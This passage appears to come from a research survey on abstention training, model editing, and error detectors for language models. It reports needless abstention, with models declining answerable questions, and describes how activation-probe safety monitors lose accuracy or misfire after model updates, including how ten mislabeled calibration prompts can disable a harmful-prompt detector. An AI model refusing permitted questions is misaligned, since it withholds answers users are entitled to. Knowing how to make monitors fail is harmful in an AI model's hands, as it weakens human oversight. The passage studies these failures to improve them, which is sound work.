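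Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that a small change to the training data can prevent much of the loss of abstention caused by reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the four models they tested declined at most 2% of unanswerable problems. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable and rewarded the models for declining them. The three larger models declined 73% to 90% of unanswerable test problems, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 1%.

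Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than five points, although it fell 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The larger models also declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions. The main results include no answerable factual questions, so the models may have become more likely to decline factual questions in general.

### Needless abstention

Training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, especially ones unlike its training data. Wei and colleagues took a model trained with R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions and tested it on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The original model got 83.0% right, but the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right. A model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so this failure depends on the training method.

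An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found a similar problem when they used R-Tuning to train Llama-3-8B on fill-in-the-blank facts. Right answers fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on questions like those used in training, but from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exams. Their method samples ten answers and rewards the model for right answers and for saying "sure" when at least five agree in meaning and "unsure" otherwise. The model trained this way got 61.7% right on TriviaQA, which suggests a confidence signal based on agreement carries over to new subjects better than fixed labels do.

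Ordinary instruction tuning can produce needless abstention too. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic questions and added "Unknown" as a third option, although every question had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described it as a placeholder for uncertainty. Comparisons between pretrained and instruction-tuned models indicate that this behavior emerges during instruction tuning. Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

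When the researchers removed the extra option, the models got about 66% of the previously declined questions right. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models could answer those questions. But guessing would give 50%, so models that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable for an application that needs reliable answers.

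### Forgetting what the model doesn't know

Teaching a model new facts can make it lose its ability to recognize what it doesn't know. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025, which was after the model's training data ended. The original model said it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied that a 14-year-old boy had died, when the correct answer was Pope Francis.

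The researchers fine-tuned two models on three sets of new facts, then asked them questions that neither model should have been able to answer. The table shows how often human judges found that a model properly acknowledged its ignorance, with ranges across the three sets.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
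| Replay | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

SEAT updates only a random subset of the weights. It also copies the training examples with different names and penalizes the model for changing its predictions on those copies. The model can then learn a fact about one person without becoming more willing to invent facts about others. This addresses the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues found. Models trained with SEAT still learned the new facts almost perfectly, so SEAT didn't preserve abstention by making them learn less.

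Rewriting a small part of the training data can change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which training examples most affected abstention in four models and rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data. Replacing those responses with abstentions made the models decline unanswerable questions more often, and replacing them with direct answers made them decline less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. Developers who check only the accuracy of a new training set could therefore miss a few influential examples that teach the model to guess.

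## Which fix loses fewer correct answers from the same starting model?

When Jinyuan Zhang applied both fixes to the same model, a calibrated veto lost 8 previously correct answers and ordinary fine-tuning lost 140. But the fine-tuned model identified more of the questions that had no valid answer. On a second set of images, the fine-tuned model lost only 4 correct answers and repaired 5 wrong ones, which makes the veto's advantage less certain.

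### One starting model, several fixes

Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, on 677 multiple-choice questions. On the evaluation questions, this corrected 57 wrong answers and lost 29 correct ones. Every fix started from the resulting checkpoint. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect the results.

The evaluation set contains 5,626 answerable items and 5,052 unanswerable ones. An unanswerable item lacks the correct option, has options that don't fit the question, or comes with the wrong image. Every item offers "none of the above", which counts as a correct abstention on an unanswerable item and as an error on an answerable one.

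The veto uses a linear probe on the model's output scores for the first token of its answer. If the probe's score is below the threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang compared the veto with two kinds of fine-tuning, both using LoRA and the same 1,354 training items as the probe. Plain abstention fine-tuning teaches the model to choose the right option or "none of the above". CLIP-UP EmbLoRA also gives the model a signal from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text.

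The last column of the table shows how many of the 57 newly repaired answers survived.

| Fix | Lost answers | Repaired answers | Accuracy on answerable items | Correct abstention on unanswerable items | New repairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 87.22% | 54.63% | 57 |
| Veto, zero-loss threshold | 0 | 0 | 87.22% | 61.94% | 57 |
| Veto, 0.5% loss limit | 8 | 0 | 87.08% | 74.05% | 55 |
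| Veto, default threshold | 298 | 0 | 81.92% | 92.16% | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 62 | 41 | 86.85% | 64.65% | 40 |
| Plain abstention fine-tuning | 140 | 33 | 85.32% | 87.47% | 23 |

EmbLoRA's accuracy was only 0.4 points below the starting model's because its 41 repairs offset most of its 62 losses. With the 0.5% limit, the veto had slightly higher accuracy than EmbLoRA and abstained correctly more often.

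Fine-tuning lost newly repaired answers at a much higher rate than older correct ones. Plain abstention fine-tuning lost 60% of the 57 newly repaired answers, but only 2% of the 4,850 that the model had also got right before its first fine-tune. For EmbLoRA, the rates were 30% and 1%. The newly repaired questions are probably harder, so some of this gap would exist even if the order of training made no difference. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model several times should check whether the latest round has undone earlier repairs.

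Plain abstention fine-tuning lost more answers than the strict vetoes partly because it abstained much more. Zhang also tried a 1% loss limit, at which the veto lost 70 answers and abstained correctly on 82.9% of unanswerable items. Linear interpolation between this setting and the default threshold suggests that a veto losing 140 answers, as many as the fine-tuned model lost, would abstain correctly on about 86% of unanswerable items. The fine-tuned model did so on 87.5% and also repaired 33 answers. Plain fine-tuning was therefore about as good as a veto that loses the same number of answers, but the veto can also be set to lose far fewer.

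With a 0.1% limit on lost correct answers, the veto lost none and correctly abstained on 66.8% of unanswerable items. EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers and correctly abstained on slightly fewer unanswerable items.

The value of the stricter veto depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Compared with the veto at the 0.5% limit, plain fine-tuning gave 99 fewer right answers but 678 more correct abstentions. If a right answer and a correct abstention are equally valuable, fine-tuning is better when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. Unanswerable questions made up 47% of this evaluation set, but the share will be far lower in many applications.

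### Threshold and detector

By default, a question counts as unanswerable if the probe assigns that label a probability above 50%. This threshold makes sense if half of all questions are unanswerable, as in the probe's training data, and if withholding a correct answer is as harmful as answering an unanswerable question. An operator who wants to protect existing correct answers needs a higher threshold.

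Zhang tested several other detectors at both their default thresholds and the 0.5% loss limit. One uses only CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the question and options. BICR predicts whether the answer is right by comparing the model's hidden states for the real image and a black one. ACR combines the maximum softmax probability with a learned prediction of correctness.

| Detector | Lost, default threshold | Correct abstention, default threshold | Lost, 0.5% limit | Correct abstention, 0.5% limit |
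|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on output scores | 298 | 92.16% | 8 | 74.05% |
| CLIP classifier | 1,162 | 85.25% | 8 | 56.59% |
| BICR | 1,148 | 95.19% | 10 | 58.23% |
| ACR, standardized inputs | 278 | 82.21% | 36 | 67.20% |

Changing the threshold reduced the number of lost correct answers by 87% to 99% and lowered correct abstention by 15 to 37 percentage points. Switching detectors at the 0.5% limit changed correct abstention by at most 17 points. The threshold therefore matters at least as much as the detector, and a comparison that leaves each detector at its default threshold would mostly measure the designers' choice of threshold.

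The detector determines how much a strict threshold can achieve. The probe and the CLIP classifier each lost 8 correct answers, but the probe added 19 points of correct abstention and the CLIP classifier added 2. BICR added less than 4 points at the strict limit, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. With so few losses allowed, the gain depends on how many unanswerable items score below nearly all the right answers.

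### A second test on new images

Zhang had used the evaluation set while developing the method, which could have favored the veto. For a fairer test, Zhang froze all the models and thresholds and ran them once on science diagrams from another collection, AI2D. This confirmation set has 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable items.

| Fix | Lost answers | Repaired answers | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
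| None | 0 | 0 | 21.69% |
| Veto, zero-loss threshold | 0 | 0 | 41.79% |
| Veto, 0.5% loss limit | 0 | 0 | 66.05% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 7 | 13 | 33.33% |
| Plain abstention fine-tuning | 4 | 5 | 70.96% |

Both vetoes kept all 836 right answers, which is good evidence that their thresholds were not merely tuned to the first set. But plain fine-tuning may well be the better fix on these images. It gave one more right answer than the veto and about 40 more correct abstentions, a lead of 4.9 points (95% interval 1.3 to 8.5). It lost 0.5% of the starting model's right answers on this set, down from 2.9% on the first.

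The loss counts are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. The 912 items are 228 questions, each repeated with its options in four different orders, and plain fine-tuning's four losses come from only three or four of those questions. The advantage in abstention also varied with the type of item. When the image didn't match the question, plain fine-tuning abstained correctly 49% of the time, compared with 34% for the veto.

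Zhang repeated part of the comparison on two models that had not been through the first fine-tune, the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the larger InternVL3-8B. On the main evaluation set, the zero-loss veto lost 2 correct answers with Qwen and 4 with InternVL, and its correct abstention rate was 2 to 3 points higher than EmbLoRA's. The full comparison, with both kinds of fine-tuning, used only one starting checkpoint from one training run.

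The comparison also covers only ways to handle unanswerable multiple-choice questions, not ordinary mistakes. The starting model got 719 answerable items wrong, and the veto could correct none of them. Zhang reports no results for reinforcement learning or for replay with a KL penalty, which preserved old skills much better than ordinary fine-tuning in other studies. The veto also used 2,406 extra labeled questions to set its threshold, which a developer could have used for training instead.

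### Corrections behind a gate

Gorban and colleagues' correctors can make any new decision in a risky situation, not only veto the model's answer. An operator who knows the right answer to a question can store it and add a *gate*, a classifier that decides whether the stored correction applies to a new question. The original model answers as before unless the gate applies the correction, which can fix an error or introduce one.

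*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, an early system of this kind. SERAC stores each correction as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". The gate estimates the probability that each stored correction is relevant to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, usually smaller model answers using the question and that correction. This lets the system also answer related questions, such as which country Boris Johnson leads.

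Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with fine-tuning on the same corrections, made ten at a time. They counted every changed answer to an unrelated question, even when the original answer was wrong, so the last two columns don't show the rate of lost correct answers.

| Task | Corrections that worked, fine-tuning | Corrections that worked, SERAC | Unrelated answers changed, fine-tuning | Unrelated answers changed, SERAC |
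|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 57% | 99% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Harder question answering | 32% | 91% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Fact-checking | 60% | 88% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

In question answering, SERAC made more of the intended corrections than fine-tuning and changed fewer unrelated answers. In fact-checking it changed more unrelated answers than fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning learned little and had a success rate close to chance. Most of SERAC's errors there came from the gate, which was right on only 71% of claims that resembled a correction but fell outside the correction's scope. Sending a question to the second model by mistake is harmful because that model knows little beyond the correction it receives. On the harder question-answering task, it could answer only 4% of the closely related questions that the gate should have left to the original model.

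Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, stored general rules instead of single answers. A typical patch is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", which should apply to a review of tacos but not to a report of an explosive in a restaurant. For an input $x$ and a patch with condition $c$ and consequence $q$, the patched prediction is

$$g(x,c)\,I(x,q)+[1-g(x,c)]\,f(x),$$

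where $g$ is the gate's probability that the condition holds, $I$ is a prediction that takes the consequence into account, and $f$ is the original prediction. Suppose the original model gives a review a 20% chance of being positive and the patch raises this to 95%. If the gate is 90% sure that the patch applies, the result is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.2=0.875$.

A few patches raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.5% on restaurant reviews that mention stars, and from 89.1% to 93.2% on reviews with slang. In a set where the patches applied to only some of the reviews, 99.4% of predictions on the other reviews stayed the same.

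Murty and colleagues then measured how many labeled examples fine-tuning needed to match the patches. It took more than 100 on the star reviews and on a task of identifying married couples in text. On the slang reviews it took only 16, but the fine-tuned model then did worse on a control set that used the same words literally, apparently because it had learned to treat "bomb" as positive regardless of context. The patched model stayed at 100% on that control set.

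Patches also need a gate that applies them to the right inputs. Seven patches together raised the score for identifying married couples from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100. Used alone, six of the seven left the score below 65.5, one as low as 49.4, because the gate often applied them to the wrong inputs. With all seven available, the system could choose the most suitable patch, but the chosen patch's condition held for only 43% of the inputs whose predictions changed.

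The third early system, GRACE, gates its corrections by the distance between hidden states (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). For each wrong answer, it saves the hidden state at one layer, together with a replacement state that leads to the right answer. It applies the replacement only when a new question's hidden state falls within a set radius of the saved one. A larger radius covers more rephrasings of the original question but also more unrelated questions.

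After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69 with GRACE and to 0.56 with fine-tuning. GRACE also scored higher on the corrected questions, 0.96 against 0.82. A classifier of US Supreme Court documents lost more. Its accuracy on older cases fell from 99% to 81% with GRACE, 52% with fine-tuning and 33% with a variant of SERAC, so even GRACE lost correct answers on at least 18% of those cases. The corrections to the classifier reflected changes in how the court's cases are categorized, so a new case could need a different label from a similar old one.

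### What later tests of model editing found

Gated corrections do much worse in later tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that earlier tests often gave the model the correct preceding words as it answered and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. They instead let each model write its own answer to the end. The table shows the results after 1,000 successive corrections on questions the models had originally got wrong.

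| Model | Corrected questions right, fine-tuning | Corrected questions right, GRACE | Unrelated answers preserved, fine-tuning | Unrelated answers preserved, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 1.8% | 20.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.9% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 100% |

Fine-tuning repaired many answers but damaged nearly all the others, while GRACE left every unrelated answer intact and repaired almost none. Neither result would be acceptable in a deployed system. GRACE failed for two main reasons. First, putting task instructions before the question changed the hidden state, often by enough to move it outside the radius within which GRACE applies a correction. In a test with single corrections, this alone reduced GRACE's score on Llama-3-8B from 0.998 to 0.412. Second, when a correction did apply, the model often gave the right answer and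 then kept writing, adding repetition or false statements.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested gated methods after 10,000 corrections in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. On Llama 3 8B, GRACE succeeded on all the exact prompts but only 13.8% of paraphrases, and SERAC failed on all of both. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that after 2,000 corrections, GRACE disturbed unrelated answers least but again handled paraphrases poorly. It also judged SERAC unsuitable for long sequences of corrections. Mitchell and colleagues had tested SERAC with no more than 75 corrections at a time.

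Liu and colleagues' own method calculates an update to selected weight matrices that produces the new facts while disturbing existing facts as little as possible. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 92.5% of the exact prompts and 71.4% of paraphrases. Its score on unrelated prompts was 20.8, compared with 21.6 for GRACE and SERAC. Those two methods don't change the weights and rarely or never changed an answer outside the exact prompts, so 21.6 is probably close to the unedited model's score, which would make the new method's net damage small. An edit counted as a success if the model gave the target answer the highest probability. This is easier than writing a complete answer correctly, which helps explain why GRACE scored 100% in this test.

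Fine-tuning's poor record also depended heavily on how researchers ran it. Earlier editing studies usually trained a model on one correction until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) returned to the standard procedure of making several passes through all the corrections. With 1,000 corrections to Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 75% to nearly 100%. The edited model still averaged only 39 on general benchmarks, compared with 57 for the unedited model. Using larger batches and training only a small, well-chosen part of the network eliminated most of that drop.

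With 3,000 corrections, the improved method succeeded on about 99% of them in all nine combinations of model and dataset. WISE, which keeps corrections in a separate memory and decides for each question whether to use it, succeeded on 4% to 38%. The average general score of the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models stayed within about 1.3 points of the original, but Mistral-7B's fell by 2 to 3 points. With 100,000 corrections to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method succeeded on 99.8%, and the model's general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

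These results make fine-tuning a much stronger competitor to gated corrections than it appeared in 2022. They don't show which method loses fewer correct answers, because the general scores are only averages. A direct comparison would apply the gate and the improved fine-tuning to the same model and the same errors, then count the lost answers item by item, as Zhang did for abstention.

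## When do detectors fail, and do they survive a model update?

Most detector results so far come from familiar kinds of questions and from the model version the detector was built for. Detectors do worse on mistakes that a model makes consistently, on unfamiliar data, and after a model update.

### Mistakes the model repeats

Semantic entropy misses a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. Under their definition, the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer.

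If semantic entropy uses the same samples, its AUROC on these errors cannot exceed 0.5. Every such error has zero entropy, so it can tie with a right answer but never score higher. If 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy, counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.4. Tan and colleagues measured values from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of factual questions. The table averages their AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

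| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Every detector does worse on the self-consistent errors, though performance drops much less for the probes than for semantic entropy. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

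Tan and colleagues' remedy uses a second model, because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The second model processes the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states gives another score.

The benefit depends heavily on the second model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.84–0.85, while adding a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters raised it to 0.87–0.88. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the best combination did not use the original model's probe at all. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having a stronger model check the answer.

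A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, although he did play with the All-Stars. A strong association between Clapton and the record label may outweigh the clue about the All-Stars.

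Their detector removes the keyword that most affects the model's answer, then measures how the model's preference among the answers changes. If the original answer was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often shifts the preference to the right one. If it was right, removing the most useful keyword tends to leave no clear preference. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns. On questions about scientists for which Llama-3.1-8B had learned the relevant facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy.

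The keyword method did less well on school mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.81 for a detector based on hidden states. It also works less well when the model lacks the relevant facts. On the full set of scientist questions, its AUROC was 0.79, while a method that compared answers with the scientists' profiles reached 0.99. An operator with a trustworthy reference source should therefore check answers against that source.

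Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, combine hidden signals with the model's verdict on its own answer. They train one detector on the answer and another on the verdict, and penalize contradictions between the two. For example, if the verdict is that the answer is right, the answer and the verdict must both be right or both be wrong. The researchers report better detection on four datasets. But both signals come from the same model, so this method offers less protection than a second model would against errors the first model makes consistently.

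### Unfamiliar data

Some detectors transfer well to new data. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2.5-7B on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. They fixed the layer in advance, so the new data could not influence that choice. Most AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.88 for probes that used only the question and 0.75 to 0.93 for probes that also used the answer.

Results for code are more mixed. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge whether each was correct. Some probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and others predicted whether the model's verdict was right. The researchers moved the probes between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks using software libraries), and between Python, C++ and Java.

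| What the probe predicts | LiveCodeBench, where it was trained | Moved to BigCodeBench | Same programming language | New programming language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Program passes, gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Verdict is right, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Verdict is right, gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

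BigCodeBench is harder for every detector, which explains part of the drop. Even a probe trained there had an AUROC of only 0.69 for predicting whether Qwen's programs would pass, so the transferred probe's 0.66 is close to the best available. In the other direction, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench. The operator would have done better there using the model's own probability that its program was correct, which scored 0.82.

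Campos and colleagues found that detectors of failing programs transfer largely because they identify problems that the model tends to fail. When the researchers compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64.

The verdict probes may have failed because the model's typical mistake changed. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss accepted 45% of its programs although 80% passed, so most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of working programs. A detector that trusted every acceptance and distrusted every rejection would have an AUROC of about 0.81 there. On BigCodeBench, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were about equally common, and the same rule would score about 0.48. The actual probe scored 0.83 on LiveCodeBench and 0.48 on BigCodeBench. This match shows how a detector can do well by learning which way a model usually errs, then fail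 when that changes, though it doesn't prove that the probe relied on the rule.

Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether the same clues still indicate an error. A question about an obscure fact looks risky in many factual datasets, which may be why Bhatnagar and colleagues' probes transferred well. Probes can transfer poorly even between datasets on the same subject. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.78 on the mathematics set they were trained for, but only 0.63 on GSM8K's easier school problems.

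Campos and colleagues also tried limiting a probe to the part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. To find that part, they copied pieces of the state from one program's run into another's and checked whether the verdict changed to match. For Qwen, this probe's AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 in a new programming language. For gpt-oss, the restriction had no significant advantage, and it did not make verdict probes reliable across benchmarks.

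Even a detector that still ranks answers well may need a new threshold. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports that probes trained on English questions still ranked many questions in other languages usefully, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of language. Statistical guarantees don't solve this problem. For example, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot-control models, notes that its guarantees on false alarms do not formally cover unseen tasks.

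### Uneven abstention across groups

A detector can reduce risk on average while making answers less reliable for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets in which a classifier could rely on a misleading clue. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients.

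Withholding uncertain predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But in recognizing hair color in photographs, it lowered accuracy for the group where the classifier was already least accurate. On a language task, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold of 1 withholds every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1:

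| | Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group B | −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In group B, the classifier is more often confidently wrong than confidently right, so the threshold removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones. An operator who looks only at average risk could miss this.

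Retraining can help here. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, which trains the classifier to do well on the group where it performs worst. With accuracy more equal across groups from the start, abstention improved accuracy for every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training, which developers don't always have.

Abstentions can also fall mainly on certain groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so people in those groups may more often have their cases decided by a human without the model's help. Jabbour and colleagues' trial with clinicians showed that decisions made after a model abstains are not always as good as those made with no AI involved. An operator should therefore measure coverage and risk for each group.

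### How an update moves the signal

A linear probe computes the score $w\cdot h+b$ from a hidden state $h$. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the same question now produces a different hidden state. As a simplified case, suppose the update rotates every state by a matrix $R$ and shifts it by a vector $d$. The frozen probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(Rh+d)+b=w\cdot Rh+w\cdot d+b.$$

Suppose the right and wrong answers originally differed along the probe's direction $w$. If the update rotates that difference by 60 degrees, the frozen probe detects only half of it, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. At 90 degrees it detects none. The right and wrong answers are still as far apart as before, so a new probe could separate them equally well. The shift $d$ adds the same amount, $w\cdot d$, to every score, which preserves the ranking but can push many scores across a fixed threshold.

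In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to two open models. The probes detected properties such as harmful requests or personal information, not wrong answers. Some updates only *quantized* the model (stored its numbers with less precision), while others fine-tuned it with LoRA.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
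|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage varied greatly by task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of those that separated safe requests from similar-looking unsafe ones. In a smaller check of 42 cases, refitting the probe to the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information in those cases, not erased it.

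Refitting a probe can recover less accuracy after longer training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts paired names with tasks, and a probe on the hidden state identified the task paired with a given name. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With refitting at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, about half the loss. The researchers caution that this comparison can't show how much information moved and how much disappeared.

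A probe fitted before retraining may stop working, even if retraining makes the model more accurate. An operator who combines the two fixes should therefore retrain first and fit the probe afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### The same threshold, a different false-alarm rate

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze both their probes for detecting harmful prompts and the probes' thresholds, each set to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

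A uniform shift in scores can produce a change of this size. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15%. The ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same. In practice, the spread of the scores often changes too. Predictions based on both the average and the spread were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false alarms in 91% of 63 cases.

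When an error detector raises a false alarm, it withholds a right answer. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% would increase the right answers withheld from 8 to 121. The detector would then lose more right answers than many fine-tunes do.

The Mistral result was the largest rise in false-alarm rate among 18 tests. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that mostly covered updates from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. In the other nine, mostly between versions that were already instruction-tuned, it doubled in two tests and fell by more than nine-tenths in one. In the test where it fell, the share of harmful prompts detected also dropped, from 74% to 37%. The two sets of tests used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

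Checking AUROC would not have caught these problems. Duan's criteria for a stale probe flagged none of the 18 cases. Across all the layers in the first set of tests, the criteria caught 2% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. An estimate based on the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts caught 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the unaffected ones.

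The remedy is to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. For an error detector, the operator also has to grade the new answers and set the threshold using only the correct ones, because some answers that used to be right may now be wrong.

That grading must be accurate. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores to a set of 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, and the threshold calculated from that set then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms is near the tenth-highest score in such a set, so ten bad examples can raise it above the scores of almost all prompts. Ten wrong answers graded as right could disable an error detector in the same way.

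### Refitting, realignment and portable probes

The most reliable way to repair a probe after a model update is to refit it on the updated model's own graded answers. Post-training does not necessarily make refitting harder. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, with the same number of labels, probes that distinguish true from false statements made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

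*Realignment* doesn't require new labels. Engineers run the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model and calculate a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, so that the old probe can use them. In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or returned to above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-alarm rate wrong. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and in 13 with another, so engineers still need to reset the threshold.

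Realignment has a further weakness for error detection, because an update can change which questions the model gets wrong but not which prompts are harmful. A perfectly realigned question-only probe would still predict the old model's errors, so it could predict a correct answer to a question that the updated model gets wrong. A detector that uses only the question's text has the same problem, although an update can't change its inputs.

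Bakker and Louizos describe probes that need no refitting when the model changes. They choose a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*, and describe each new case by the angle between its hidden state and that of each anchor:

$$s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

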